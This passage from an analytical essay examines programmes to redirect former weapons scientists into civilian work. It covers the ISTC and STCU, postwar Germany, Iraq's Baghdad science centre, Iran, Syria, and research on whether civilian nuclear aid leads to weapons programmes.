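Knowledge can also spread without scientists emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argued that the danger was shifting from emigration to the training of foreign specialists at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A grant to one professor does little to stop a university from selling places on a course. In 1996 the National Research Council had warned that one or two people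 like Klaus Fuchs could do the damage, and that the ISTC could not by itself prevent determined espionage. It thought that reducing the motive to sell knowledge was a realistic goal.

If very few scientists moved to countries of concern, the programme may have worked, but the danger may also have been small from the start or have passed as Russia recovered. Russia's economy grew by about 6 per cent a year between 1998 and 2006. By 2007, officials at 14 of the 22 institutes that GAO visited said that they were paying salaries regularly and saw little danger of scientists moving to countries of concern. One Ukrainian institute had just spent $500,000 on a renovation that included a marble foyer. But institute officials are not the best source on what their staff would do for money, and only four or five years earlier a fifth of the scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey had said they would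 consider going.

The funders could have produced better evidence. According to Alessi and Lehman, American officials gave each ISTC proposal a priority rating because there was not enough money for all the good ones. Teams just below the funding cutoff would have made a natural comparison for those just above it, much as in Ganguli's study of physicists. Following both groups for ten years would have shown whether grants affected where people worked, at least for those researchers could still find. Russia might well have objected to foreigners tracking its weapons scientists, and the grant agreements did not allow such tracking even for recipients.

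The evidence therefore supports the first half of the third premise quite well. Weapons scientists who had lost their income were happy to do civilian research, and payment probably made at least some of them less interested in working for a hostile state. There is little evidence for the second half. Many recipients split their time between civilian projects and institutes that still did weapons work, and there are few confirmed cases of recipients moving to lasting civilian jobs.

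### Russia and the United States withdraw

In August 2010 President Medvedev's office announced that Russia would leave the ISTC. Sergei Kislyak, who had negotiated the centre's creation and was by then Russia's ambassador in Washington, said its mission "has been accomplished", according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011). The centre had cost its donors about $1 billion. Its director was negotiating to wind down 355 Russian projects over several years and planned to continue the centre's work in other former Soviet states.

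Pride and secrecy probably contributed to the decision. Russian officials had come to see foreign aid as an embarrassing reminder of the 1990s. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, said both countries' security services had long worried that scientists would give away secrets while working together. But the stated reason was also broadly true. Russia could afford to pay its weapons scientists again, and it had begun a $700 billion programme to modernise its armed forces.

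American experts disagreed about what the money had achieved. Matthew Bunn of Harvard called it a lifeline for people who might otherwise have become desperate enough to sell their services. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, thought the programme had probably undone any good it did by supporting institutes that were still weapons institutes. They may both be right, since Bunn was talking about the spread of weapons to other countries and Sokolski about Russia's own arsenal.

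The STCU kept American support for longer. In September 2025 its board, with American representatives present, approved $16.2 million in funding for the year. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists the STCU among them. It describes membership of these bodies as contrary to American interests and gives no separate reason for leaving the STCU. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the 66 collectively as "anti-American, useless, or wasteful".

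Russia's Defence Ministry had already accused the centre in 2022 of distributing grants for Pentagon research on biological weapons, Euromaidan Press reports. The accusation was easy to make because the centre's purpose was to pay former weapons scientists to do biology. Western governments and the STCU rejected it.

Kyiv Post's *Trump Pulls US Out of 66 International Bodies, Including Ukraine Nuclear Watchdog* reports that two senior Western officials, speaking anonymously, called the US withdrawal a tangible risk. The European Union still funds the STCU, but the United States was one of its two main donors and supplied about 72 per cent of its project money in the late 1990s. The United States had also been helping Ukrainian scientists displaced by the Russian invasion to find work. Russia had the money to employ its own scientists when it left the ISTC, but Ukraine is at war and much less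 able to replace the American support.

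## Redirection after defeat, disarmament or attack

The Soviet programmes had two advantages: the scientists' own governments agreed to them, and the laboratories were still standing. The fourth premise, that government and circumstances let the change last, is harder to satisfy in countries that have lost a war, given up their weapons or come under attack. In each case it helps to ask who wanted the scientists to change jobs, what other work they could get, whether they were safe, and who else was trying to recruit them.

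### Germany after 1945

The Allies wanted to end German weapons research and use some of the scientists in their own weapons programs. In April 1946 the Allied Control Council, the four occupying powers' governing body in Germany, banned research of a mainly military nature and applied work in fields such as nuclear physics and rocket propulsion. Meanwhile the United States was recruiting German specialists under Operation Paperclip. In *Iraq's WMD Scientists in the Crossfire*, Hunter and Salama put the number at 700 scientists, who came with their families, and say the purpose was to keep them from defecting to the Soviet Union. Counts that include later arrivals reach about 1,600. In October 1946 the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 specialists from its own zone, most of them without their consent.

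Many of the rocket engineers changed employers but kept working on weapons. Wernher von Braun's team built missiles for the US Army before moving to NASA, the civilian space agency, in 1960.

Many of those who stayed in Germany did move permanently to civilian work. In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and the Allied research controls ended the next year. By then the economy was growing fast, and companies and universities had posts to fill. In 1957, when Chancellor Adenauer wanted nuclear arms for the new West German army, 18 leading physicists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, publicly refused to help make or test them. They could refuse without losing their careers. In Iraq about twenty years later, the nuclear scientist Hussein Shahristani refused to work on a bomb, and Hunter and Salama report that the regime tortured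 him and imprisoned him for 11 years.

The German result is hard to credit to any one policy, because the research ban, the occupation, the alliance with the United States and the economic recovery all favored the same outcome. The ban also had a drawback, since it left West Germany with very little work for people who knew how to build rockets.

### The German rocket engineers in Egypt

Around 1960 Egypt hired several of these engineers, some from a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart, to build ballistic missiles. It test-launched four rockets in July 1962. Israel saw the missiles as a serious threat, and its intelligence service set out to frighten the Germans away. In September 1962 Heinz Krug, who ran a Munich company supplying the programme, disappeared. In November a parcel bomb maimed the secretary of Wolfgang Pilz, one of the leading engineers, and another killed five Egyptians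 at a rocket factory. The following March, Swiss police arrested two men for threatening the daughter of the engineer Paul Goercke to make him come home.

The arrests caused a scandal, and the Germans did not all leave. West German politicians discussed a law to force them to return but did not pass one. In the mid-1960s, the engineers began to receive job offers in West Germany, and most returned within a few years.

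The threats may have made the job offers more attractive, because they applied to people working for Egypt, and an engineer who accepted a job in Germany could reasonably expect them to stop. The programme was also short of money and had never solved its guidance problems. The order of events is therefore consistent with jobs having worked where threats had failed, but does not establish it.

### South Africa and Libya

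South Africa's government decided to disarm. President F. W. de Klerk ended the nuclear weapons programme soon after taking office in 1989, and his government dismantled six finished bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. There was no large foreign scheme to employ the staff. Some stayed with the state arms company or the atomic energy corporation, while others lost their jobs. One group of former employees threatened to reveal what they knew unless they received better severance pay.

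The chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, caused more alarm. Its head, the army cardiologist Wouter Basson, travelled to Libya several times after the programme closed. The United States and Britain complained, and in 1995 Nelson Mandela's government took Basson back into the military medical service. This may count as redirection by the definition used here, since his new job was medicine, but the government rehired him mainly to keep watch on him.

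South African expertise did reach Libya by another route. In 2004 South African police arrested several people over equipment for a Libyan uranium enrichment plant. One of them, Gerhard Wisser, owned an engineering company that had earlier supplied South Africa's enrichment programme. A scheme for unemployed weapons scientists would not have included him, because he was a contractor with his own business.

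Libya had bought much of its nuclear equipment through the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and had relatively few experienced specialists. After Muammar Gaddafi renounced his weapons programmes in December 2003, the United States began to offer civilian projects to the staff. *Scientist Engagement & Redirection*, by the American nuclear security agency NNSA, describes partnerships in which former weapons personnel from Libya and elsewhere worked with American companies on commercial technologies, but it gives no figures for jobs. *Securing WMD Expertise*, by Smallwood and Liimatainen, reports that the Libyan programme started so suddenly that it took staff and money from the one in Iraq. An uprising and a NATO bombing campaign overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, so any arrangements his government had made for these people lasted less than eight years.

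### The science centre in Baghdad

The plan for Iraq borrowed from the Moscow science centre, but the two places had almost nothing else in common. Before the American-led invasion of 2003, most of Iraq's weapons specialists worked for the Military Industrialization Commission, a group of state companies that made both military and civilian goods. The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), which ran the occupation, moved roughly 50,000 of the commission's employees to the Ministry of Finance, where they had little pay and nothing to do. Another order banned senior members of the ruling Baath Party, including many of the leading weapons experts, from government jobs. Meanwhile, looters had stripped factories and laboratories, taking even the doors and electrical wiring. The occupiers had therefore helped put weapons scientists out of work before trying to hire them.

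In December 2003, the US State Department announced a programme to find civilian work for Iraqi weapons experts and discourage them from leaving Iraq (U.S. Department of State, *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts Short-term Program*, 2003). An Iraqi International Center for Science and Industry would pay stipends and develop projects for rebuilding the country. The Washington Times (2003) reported that an early idea was a desalination plant.

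Nobody knew how many people the centre should serve. The State Department spoke of "hundreds", while the former weapons inspector Jonathan Tucker thought Iraq had trained more than a thousand PhDs in weapons work, according to Jaffe's *US sponsors Iraqi scientists*. Alexander Dehgan, the biologist and lawyer who set up the centre, told the United States Institute of Peace's *Iraq Experience Project* (2004) that he was looking for about 500 people among the commission's 40,000 employees. The Iraq Survey Group, the intelligence-led team hunting for weapons, at first refused to share its information. Dehgan's colleagues began with an incomplete list Iraq had once drawn up for United Nations inspectors, and searched 40 to 50 years of Iraqi scientific publications. Then they asked each scientist who came forward to recommend others.

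Dehgan wanted to recruit technicians as well as famous scientists. He had noticed that senior weapons scientists mostly run laboratories and write grant applications, and that some technicians had more of the knowledge directly useful for making a weapon. He rented a house near two universities and called it the House of Wisdom, after a medieval centre of learning in Baghdad. Money could not be transferred into Iraq, so he carried cash across the border from Kuwait. He initially hired 50 specialists, and the head of the CPA wrote to Iraqi ministers offering them teams of scientists whose salaries the Americans would pay.

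Dehgan said that State Department lawyers were a bigger obstacle than the war zone. In January 2004 he proposed making the centre an intergovernmental organisation, which Iraq could later join as an equal partner. That would have resembled the arrangement in Moscow and made the centre a less obviously American target. The lawyers rejected the idea as too risky. They recommended it six months later, but by then the CPA had dissolved and could no longer be a partner.

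### What happened to the money

The centre had an initial $2 million from an American emergency fund. The State Department expected a further $20 million, and the CPA had budgeted $37.5 million of Iraqi oil revenue for the scientists' best proposals. Peter Smallwood, who became the centre's executive director in August 2004, reports with Liimatainen that neither of the larger sums arrived. Hunter and Salama cite a projected budget of $102 million to $113.4 million for several related programmes up to 2006 and say it was difficult to trace how much went to employing scientists.

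The size of these announcements seems to have hurt funding. At least four American bodies had proposed or started schemes for Iraqi weapons scientists by the end of 2003, and officials in Washington got the impression that the work was well funded. Partly for this reason, the White House requested no new money for it in the first few years. The centre also had no director for two months, during which the scientists lost confidence and the staff lost information and materials.

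Membership grew to more than 120. Ministries hired two dozen members, universities hired a few more, and the rest remained unemployed and lived on the centre's stipend. The centre could not fund any of the large proposals, such as building water treatment plants and restarting pesticide factories. Yet in January 2005 the State Department's spokesman said that the programme had successfully employed about 120 former weapons scientists in other fields, according to United Press International's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005). He was probably counting everyone who received a stipend, much as officials in the Soviet programmes had counted everyone who worked on a grant.

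More money might have paid for real jobs, but a lack of money was not the only problem. The first $2 million alone comes to almost $17,000 for each of 120 members, more than the roughly $11,000 that the Moscow centre spent per participant. However, the Baghdad money also had to cover renovating a house, guards and two generators, while the Moscow money paid for research in an existing laboratory.

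The programme grew very slowly after that. According to a leaked cable, the U.S. Department of State's *Transition of the Iraq Scientist Engagement Program (ISEP)* (2009), it had engaged just over 140 people since 2003. The department did not plan a substantial expansion until then, and by 2011 a scheme offering research grants and fellowships had replaced the centre and its stipends.

### The danger of taking the offer

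Joining an American programme in Iraq could get a scientist killed, whereas civilian work in Russia carried few personal risks. David Kay, who led the Iraq Survey Group until January 2004, told CNN that one scientist had been killed immediately after talking to the group and that another had survived six bullets. Dehgan said insurgents saw cooperation as a "death sentence". He tried to reduce the risk by keeping the centre outside the fortified Green Zone, driving an old Iraqi car and going without body armour. By 2005 the insurgency had grown, and many of the centre's members were too frightened to look for any government or private job, preferring to stay inconspicuous and collect the stipend.

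Many academics with no connection to weapons were also in danger. In September 2005 the Ministry of Higher Education said that assassins had killed 146 university professors in two years, and some of the victims taught Arabic or history. Hunter and Salama report several explanations, including sectarian militias and kidnappers who thought professionals were rich. The Iraqi nuclear scientist Imad Khadduri doubted that the insurgents had any reason to attack scientists. It is therefore unclear how many of the dead were killed for working with the Americans, though the former inspectors Hunter and Salama interviewed thought that was the usual reason.

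The scientists had grounds to fear the Americans too. Coalition forces held several of them at Camp Cropper, a detention site for important prisoners. In early 2004 the camp returned the body of Mohammad Munim al-Izmerly, a 65-year-old chemistry professor, with a death certificate that gave natural causes. His family asked for an autopsy, which found that he had died of a head injury, most likely from a blow. The Americans suspected another scientist, Huda Ammash, of restarting a biological weapons programme, but Rod Barton, a former adviser to the survey group, said there had been no such programme. They held her without charge for more than two and a half years and released her in December 2005.

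Charles Duelfer, Kay's successor, wrote that most people connected with the old programmes tried to avoid being found. Those who came forward risked prison, as well as revenge from the regime's supporters if they cooperated. One part of the American government was offering stipends to the same group that another part was detaining, and Smallwood and Liimatainen say many of them wondered which part they were dealing with.

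Others had proposed ways around this. In June 2003 the Carnegie Endowment (2003) argued for giving most of the experts a formal amnesty and a job in return for cooperation, while punishing the programme's top managers and those responsible for gas attacks. In support, it claimed that more than 50,000 Soviet scientists had found jobs in peaceful enterprises. This claim confuses jobs with short research grants, but the proposal does not depend on it. Agres reported that the US Senate had already passed a bill to let up to 500 Iraqi weapons scientists settle in America with their families if they shared what they knew. The former inspector David Albright also wanted to move scientists out of the country. This would have protected them and kept them away from other buyers, but it would also have removed people whom Iraq needed to repair its power stations and refineries.

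### Whether the Iraqi scientists were a risk at all

In June 2003 John Bolton, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told Congress that the scientists and technicians were the biggest threat left over from Iraq's weapons programmes. Kay and another former inspector, Scott Ritter, disagreed. Kay said Iraq's neighbours were generally more advanced, and anyone who wanted nuclear technology would do better to approach the Khan network. Ritter thought the Iraqis had never produced efficient weapons.

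The disagreement is partly about who would want the expertise. Kay's argument is convincing for a state with a nuclear programme but weaker for a militia that wants a crude chemical weapon, because Iraqi chemists had made mustard gas and nerve agents in quantity during the 1980s. Smallwood and Liimatainen accept that much of the expertise was out of date and of little use to advanced programmes. But they report that insurgents spent years looking for weapons experts, and that in 2006 the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq publicly appealed for such experts to join. Smallwood had run the redirection programme and so had a reason to think it mattered, but the public appeal did take place.

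At least one specialist, Abu Malik, did join the insurgency. In January 2015 the US military announced that an air strike near Mosul had killed him, describing him as a chemical weapons engineer for the Islamic State group (ISIS). It said he had worked at Saddam Hussein's main chemical weapons plant and had joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005, when the Baghdad centre was running out of money. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical treaty, later concluded that ISIS had used chemical weapons in Syria, as Hammoud (2026) notes in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*. Bolton was therefore right that the danger existed, even if he exaggerated it. But a job might not have kept Abu Malik out of the insurgency, since he may have joined out of conviction.

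Other governments were also interested in Iraq's scientists. Tucker thought the American offer might be "too little, too late", since key scientists had already gone to Syria, Sudan and elsewhere. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq*, the former head of Iraq's long-range missile programme had reportedly fled to Iran. Scientists told Dehgan that both Iranians and insurgents had approached them while they were at home without a salary. Dehgan was able to pay former senior Baathists despite the ban because his money came from the State Department, not the CPA.

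Smallwood and Liimatainen's main lesson from Iraq is that redirection programs need to start quickly. An American agency normally needs at least 18 to 24 months to get new money approved, while weapons scientists lose their supervision and pay on the day their government falls. They proposed a reserve team of scientists who would keep their ordinary jobs until called up, a standing budget that did not expire at the end of the year, and one office in charge. These proposals seem sensible and would probably have prevented the staffing gap and the confusion over money, but they would have done much less to prevent the killings.

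### The killing of Iranian scientists

Nobody has offered Iran's nuclear scientists a comparable programme. Their government employs them and wants them to continue their work. Israel and the United States have tried to stop that work, including by killing the scientists who do it.

Between 2010 and 2012 attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers, three with bombs and one by shooting. Iran blamed Israel. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the organiser of Iran's past weapons research, was shot dead in November 2020. Iran's parliament responded with a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent, use more advanced centrifuges and reduce some international monitoring unless sanctions were eased. Agahi cites this response in arguing, correctly, that the programme expanded after the killing. But the law was also a response to the sanctions, so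 the killing may have prompted it without being its main cause.

The attacks of June 2025 were on a larger scale and reportedly killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. Agahi reports that Joshua Zarka, the Israeli ambassador in Paris, expected the loss of the most senior experts to set back any Iranian attempt to rebuild. Nuclear experts replied that Iran had others who could continue, although replacing the most experienced would take time. Both positions allow for a delay. Its length depends on how many younger colleagues the victims had already trained, and outsiders have little information about that.

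Killing weapons scientists can also make redirection harder, which neither side of this exchange considered. The German engineers in Egypt could escape the danger by going home, but an Iranian scientist cannot be sure that changing jobs would make him safer. Fereydoon Abbasi survived a bomb in 2010 and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation the next year. He left that post in 2013 and later sat in parliament, but Israel killed him in June 2025. Israeli officials may have believed that he was still involved in weapons work. Even so, a scientist who expects to remain a target because of what he knows has less reason to leave the programme and good reason to stay close to the state that guards him. He would also be unwise to put his name on a list of weapons experts, and every redirection programme has begun with such a list.

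### Syria in 2026

In 2011, Smallwood and Liimatainen listed Syria among the countries where an opportunity for redirection might one day arise. That opportunity came in December 2024, when rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and given up 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents, but Assad's government had hidden part of the programme and continued to use chemical weapons. The new government has let inspectors in. Hammoud reports that by September 2026 they had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed since 2014. On 24 November, the OPCW's director-general commended Syria's cooperation, the Syrian state news agency reported (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

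The former weapons staff matter to this work mainly as witnesses. The new authorities told the OPCW that they lacked the knowledge to identify what Assad had failed to declare (al-bab, *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts*, 2026). More than 100 undeclared sites may have been involved, and inspectors have been interviewing former chemical weapons experts and reading thousands of documents (Kimball, *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, 2026). The OPCW's plan includes an inventory of people as well as sites, equipment and chemicals (UN Geneva, 2025). According to Noon Post, the interviews also matter because unmonitored experts could help someone rebuild the capability.

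Some of the same people are also suspects. In May 2026 Syria said it had detained 18 people, including senior technical officials. In July it arrested a former senior official of the Scientific Studies and Research Center, the programme's central institution (Jairoudieh, *Syria’s Interior Ministry arrests former regime official over sarin weapons program*, 2026). The authorities say he was in charge of sarin depots and chemical weapons manufacturing (CNA, *Syria says arrested Assad-era officer specialising in chemical weapons*, 2026). By September the government was preparing a first court hearing for suspects (CNA, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026).

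The case for trials is very strong. The sarin attack on Ghouta in 2013 alone killed more than a thousand people. But a chemist who filled no bombs and gave no orders may see the arrests and decide to say nothing, or to leave, as many Iraqis did. The Carnegie Endowment's old distinction between the leaders and everyone else might help if the government announced clearly who belonged to each group.

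Much less is known about civilian work for former weapons staff. Canada, France, Germany, Qatar, Turkey, Britain and the United States support Syria through the Breath of Freedom Task Force. Its two stated aims are to find and destroy the remnants of the programme and to build up the government's capacity to do so. Neither aim includes employment for these staff, though some might find work in the destruction effort, where their knowledge would be useful. The research centre still exists. *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that inspectors met its new director-general in April 2025. The centre could employ chemists on civilian projects under OPCW inspection, which would be cheaper and faster than building a new institution, as the Americans tried to do in Baghdad. It is unclear whether the centre is doing so, or whether anyone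 abroad has tried to recruit its former staff.

### Conditions that recur in the better outcomes

| Case | Who wanted the change | Work on offer | Safety | Other bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | The Allies, then its own government | Posts in industry and universities | Generally safe | The Allies' weapons programmes |
| German engineers in Egypt | Israel and West Germany | Jobs at home | In danger while working for Egypt | Egypt |
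| South Africa | Its own government | Some state posts, some layoffs | Generally safe | Libya |
| Libya | Its own government, under foreign pressure | Projects with American companies | Uncertain after 2011 | Unclear |
| Iraq | The occupying powers | Stipends and a few jobs | In danger, especially if they accepted | Iran and insurgents |
| Iran | Israel and the United States | None | In danger | Their own government |
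| Syria | The new government and the OPCW | Unclear | At risk of arrest | Unclear |

Redirection seems to have worked best in West Germany and among the engineers who came home from Egypt, and noticeably less well in South Africa's nuclear programme. In all three cases, the scientists lived under a government that accepted the change and was strong enough to keep its promises, and they could leave weapons work without putting themselves in greater danger. People generally took new jobs when these were available soon after the old work ended, and the trouble in South Africa came from those who had lost their posts or had never been on the payroll. Iraq in 2004 had a few jobs but none of the other conditions. Redirection therefore seems to fail most often where foreign governments are most worried about weapons expertise.

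Seven cases are too few to show which condition matters most. They involve different weapons and groups ranging from a few dozen engineers to a whole country's scientists. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a stable government usually brings both safety and jobs. Success is also easy to overstate, because a scientist who quietly sold his knowledge would not appear in any of these histories. Abu Malik is known only because the US military announced his death.

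## Civilian programmes that keep weapons skills in reserve

A scientist who takes a civilian job and stays in it may still keep the skills a weapons programme would need. The fifth premise is that civilian work does not keep those skills in reserve. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear technology, because governments have helped one another with civilian nuclear programmes since the 1950s and have left records of it.

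### Latency, hedging and secret weapons programmes

Latency is the ability to build a weapon later, maintained through civilian skills and facilities. A state can have this ability without wanting a weapon. Japan and Germany, for example, have the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons but have chosen not to.

Estimates of a state's latency depend on what is counted. The Carnegie Endowment focuses on enrichment and reprocessing plants. The political scientists Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke used a broader index of seven resources. Four are types of specialist: metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear scientists and engineers, and experts in electronics and explosives. The other three are uranium deposits and the capacity to produce nitric acid and electricity. On this index, a country's latency does not change when a physicist moves from a warhead laboratory to a power company.

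A secret weapons programme involves more than the ability to build weapons. The political scientist Christopher Way, whose list of nuclear programmes many researchers use, counts a state as pursuing nuclear weapons once it has taken an important step towards them, such as making a cabinet-level decision, moving towards making a weapon, or developing technology that has no other use.

A hedging state deliberately keeps open the option of building nuclear weapons but has not decided to build them. In the late 1940s Sweden designed its nuclear energy programme partly to lay the foundation for a bomb, since generating electricity would also produce plutonium, as Miller recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). The same reactors in a country that wanted only electricity would have provided latency, the technical capacity to build a bomb, without hedging, because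 the two cases differ only in the government's intentions.

Hedging complicates redirection because the same job may satisfy both the foreign funder and the host government. The funder pays for a weapons designer to do harmless research, and the government can still recall that designer to weapons work.

### Atoms for Peace and India's test

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States offered other countries research reactors, fuel, declassified papers and training, and in return they promised not to use the help for weapons. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was supposed to spread the technology and check that countries kept their promises. American officials also expected to gain influence. According to Miller, a 1957 National Security Council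 report argued that American leadership in civilian nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and other checks against military use.

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found that supplier governments mostly gave nuclear help for strategic reasons, such as strengthening their ties with the recipient. He found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided their choices.

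India used civilian nuclear assistance to develop an explosive device. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States provided its heavy water. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement provided for no inspections. Indian scientists also trained in North American laboratories. India then built its own reprocessing plant, extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and used it in a device exploded on 18 May 1974. The government called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise. Canada disagreed and cut off nuclear cooperation.

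The test shows that a state can use civilian help to build a bomb, but not that the help made India want one. Researchers commonly date India's weapons programme from 1964, four years after the reactor started up and the same year as China's first nuclear test. India may have started the programme because it had the reactor or because it feared China.

After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their terms. From 1978 the United States would export nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the group adopted the same rule in 1992. These rules cover plants and materials but not scientists who have already finished their training.

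### Whether civilian help leads to weapons programmes

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) argued that India's case was part of a wider pattern. He found that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they face security threats. He counted help that most governments consider harmless, such as training scientists.

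For his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), Fuhrmann counted the agreements that had entitled each country to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge, for each year between 1950 and 2000. He then estimated how this number affected the chance that a country that had not yet started a weapons programme would do so in a given year. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and other factors, he found that each additional agreement raised this chance by 11 per cent.

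Fuhrmann's example is Argentina, which had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when it began its programme. He puts the increase in hazard at 88 per cent, which is eight times 11. But the effects compound in the kind of model he used, so the increase should be about 130 per cent. Even so, the starting risk is very low. Miller's data imply that about 15 weapons programmes began in about 6,200 country-years, or roughly one in 400. For a country at that average rate, a 130 per cent increase would raise the risk to about one in 180 each year.

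The estimate also depends heavily on the other factors in the model. Without them, each agreement raised the hazard by less than 2 per cent. An enduring rival raised it by 868 per cent, so rivalry seems to matter far more than a few extra agreements.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had received technical help from the IAEA with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing. The fuel cycle is the part of civilian nuclear work closest to making a bomb. The IAEA also carries out nuclear inspections.

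One objection to both studies is that states already seeking weapons ask for more help. Fuhrmann tried to address this by estimating two equations together, one for how many agreements a country had and one for whether it was pursuing weapons. Agreements still had a significant effect. But this method works only if some of the factors that affect how many agreements a country has do not directly affect its interest in weapons. The price of oil may well meet this condition. Fuhrmann also used whether a country was a rival of a superpower and whether it had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both could easily affect its interest in a bomb. His result makes reverse causation less likely as a full explanation but does not rule it out.

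Foreign help may also be less useful than it looks. Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the states that seek it are often the least able to use it. A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco, but they were incomplete and came without the designers' tacit knowledge. Pakistan needed about six years to complete a working design, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges themselves took an average of two years.

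### Power stations and foreign pressure

Miller disputes the link between nuclear energy and weapons more directly. He compared countries that had a power reactor running or under construction with countries that had neither.

| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a weapon | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
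| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| American intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of seeking weapons in which a country faced American sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

Countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrial, which may partly explain why the first row seems to support Fuhrmann. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were only 40 per cent higher for countries with reactors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it began to pursue weapons. Miller acknowledges that, with so few cases, his tests could have missed a moderate effect.

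His explanation is that an energy programme gives foreign governments something to watch and threaten. Sweden's plan for a bomb ran into this problem. Its reactors used American heavy water, which it had promised to use peacefully, and by 1963 officials had concluded that reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper. The more Sweden relied on American supplies, the more it stood to lose by building a weapon. In Taiwan, most officials at a 1977 meeting said they had to accept American demands, because nuclear power would soon provide half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

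These restraints sometimes fail. South Africa used its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant that later made material for bombs, and American intelligence mostly underestimated what it was doing. In *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020), the think tank CNAS predicted that sanctions would also become less effective as countries found ways to reduce their impact.

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted all kinds of help, including training. Miller deliberately excluded research reactors and looked only at power stations, which need foreign suppliers for decades. Redirection is closer to what Fuhrmann studied, since a grant to a physicist creates no lasting need for imported fuel. But most of the agreements in his data helped countries acquire new expertise, whereas redirection involves people who already have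 it.

### How Saddam Hussein kept his scientists

Iraq offers more direct evidence about existing expertise. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group questioned many of the officials and scientists involved. Its 2004 key findings, which open with *Regime Strategic Intent*, conclude that Saddam Hussein ended the nuclear programme in 1991 but wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons once UN sanctions ended. There was no written plan, but his lieutenants understood the goal from their long association with him and his occasional remarks.

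Around 1992 the Iraqi government moved many nuclear scientists to related jobs in the Military Industrialization Commission, partly to preserve what the Iraq Survey Group calls their "intellectual capital". The group also heard that scientists were leaving the atomic energy commission in 1999 because conditions were so poor. Saddam responded by raising salaries and forbidding them to leave. He later ordered the commission's head to keep its nuclear scientists together so their skills would be available for new projects. The Moscow science centre also offered steady pay, research posts and intact teams, but for nearly the opposite purpose.

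The policy worked much better for some weapons than for others. Iraq's ability to restart its nuclear programme decayed steadily after 1991, even though many of the scientists had related work. Missile skills lasted better. The UN allowed Iraq to have missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, so its engineers kept designing and building them. After UN inspectors left in 1998, the engineers drew up plans for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, though none of these reached production.

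Iraq's chemical industry employed researchers, production managers and weapons experts from the old chemical programme. The survey group judged that by 2003 Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. A former nerve agent expert estimated that nerve agents would take two years, if Iraq could import the ingredients. Until 1995, staff at the Al Hakam plant made a pesticide from a bacterium related to anthrax, which would have kept up the basic skills needed to produce and dry anthrax spores. The survey group found no evidence that staff made the pesticide for this purpose, although Iraq had chosen the same product in 1991 as a cover for the plant's weapons work.

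The difference may be because the missile engineers continued to make complete missiles, while the nuclear scientists had only parts of their former work. If so, the subject of a civilian job matters less than whether it includes the whole process, from design to production and testing. But the comparison covers only one country, where the nuclear programme had also lost its plants and the missile programme had help from Russian engineers. The testimony is also imperfect, because many of the detainees feared prosecution and some blamed colleagues who were dead or had fled.

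Even with access to the people involved, the survey group struggled to establish why Iraq's atomic energy commission bought new machine tools in 2001 and 2002. The minister in charge of military industry suspected that Saddam wanted to restart the nuclear programme. But the commission's head said he was modernising non-nuclear research, and former employees described the purchases as "cheap Taiwanese machines" that often broke. Iraq had declared the machines to the UN, and the survey group found no evidence of concerted efforts to restart the programme.

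### The conversion of Fordow

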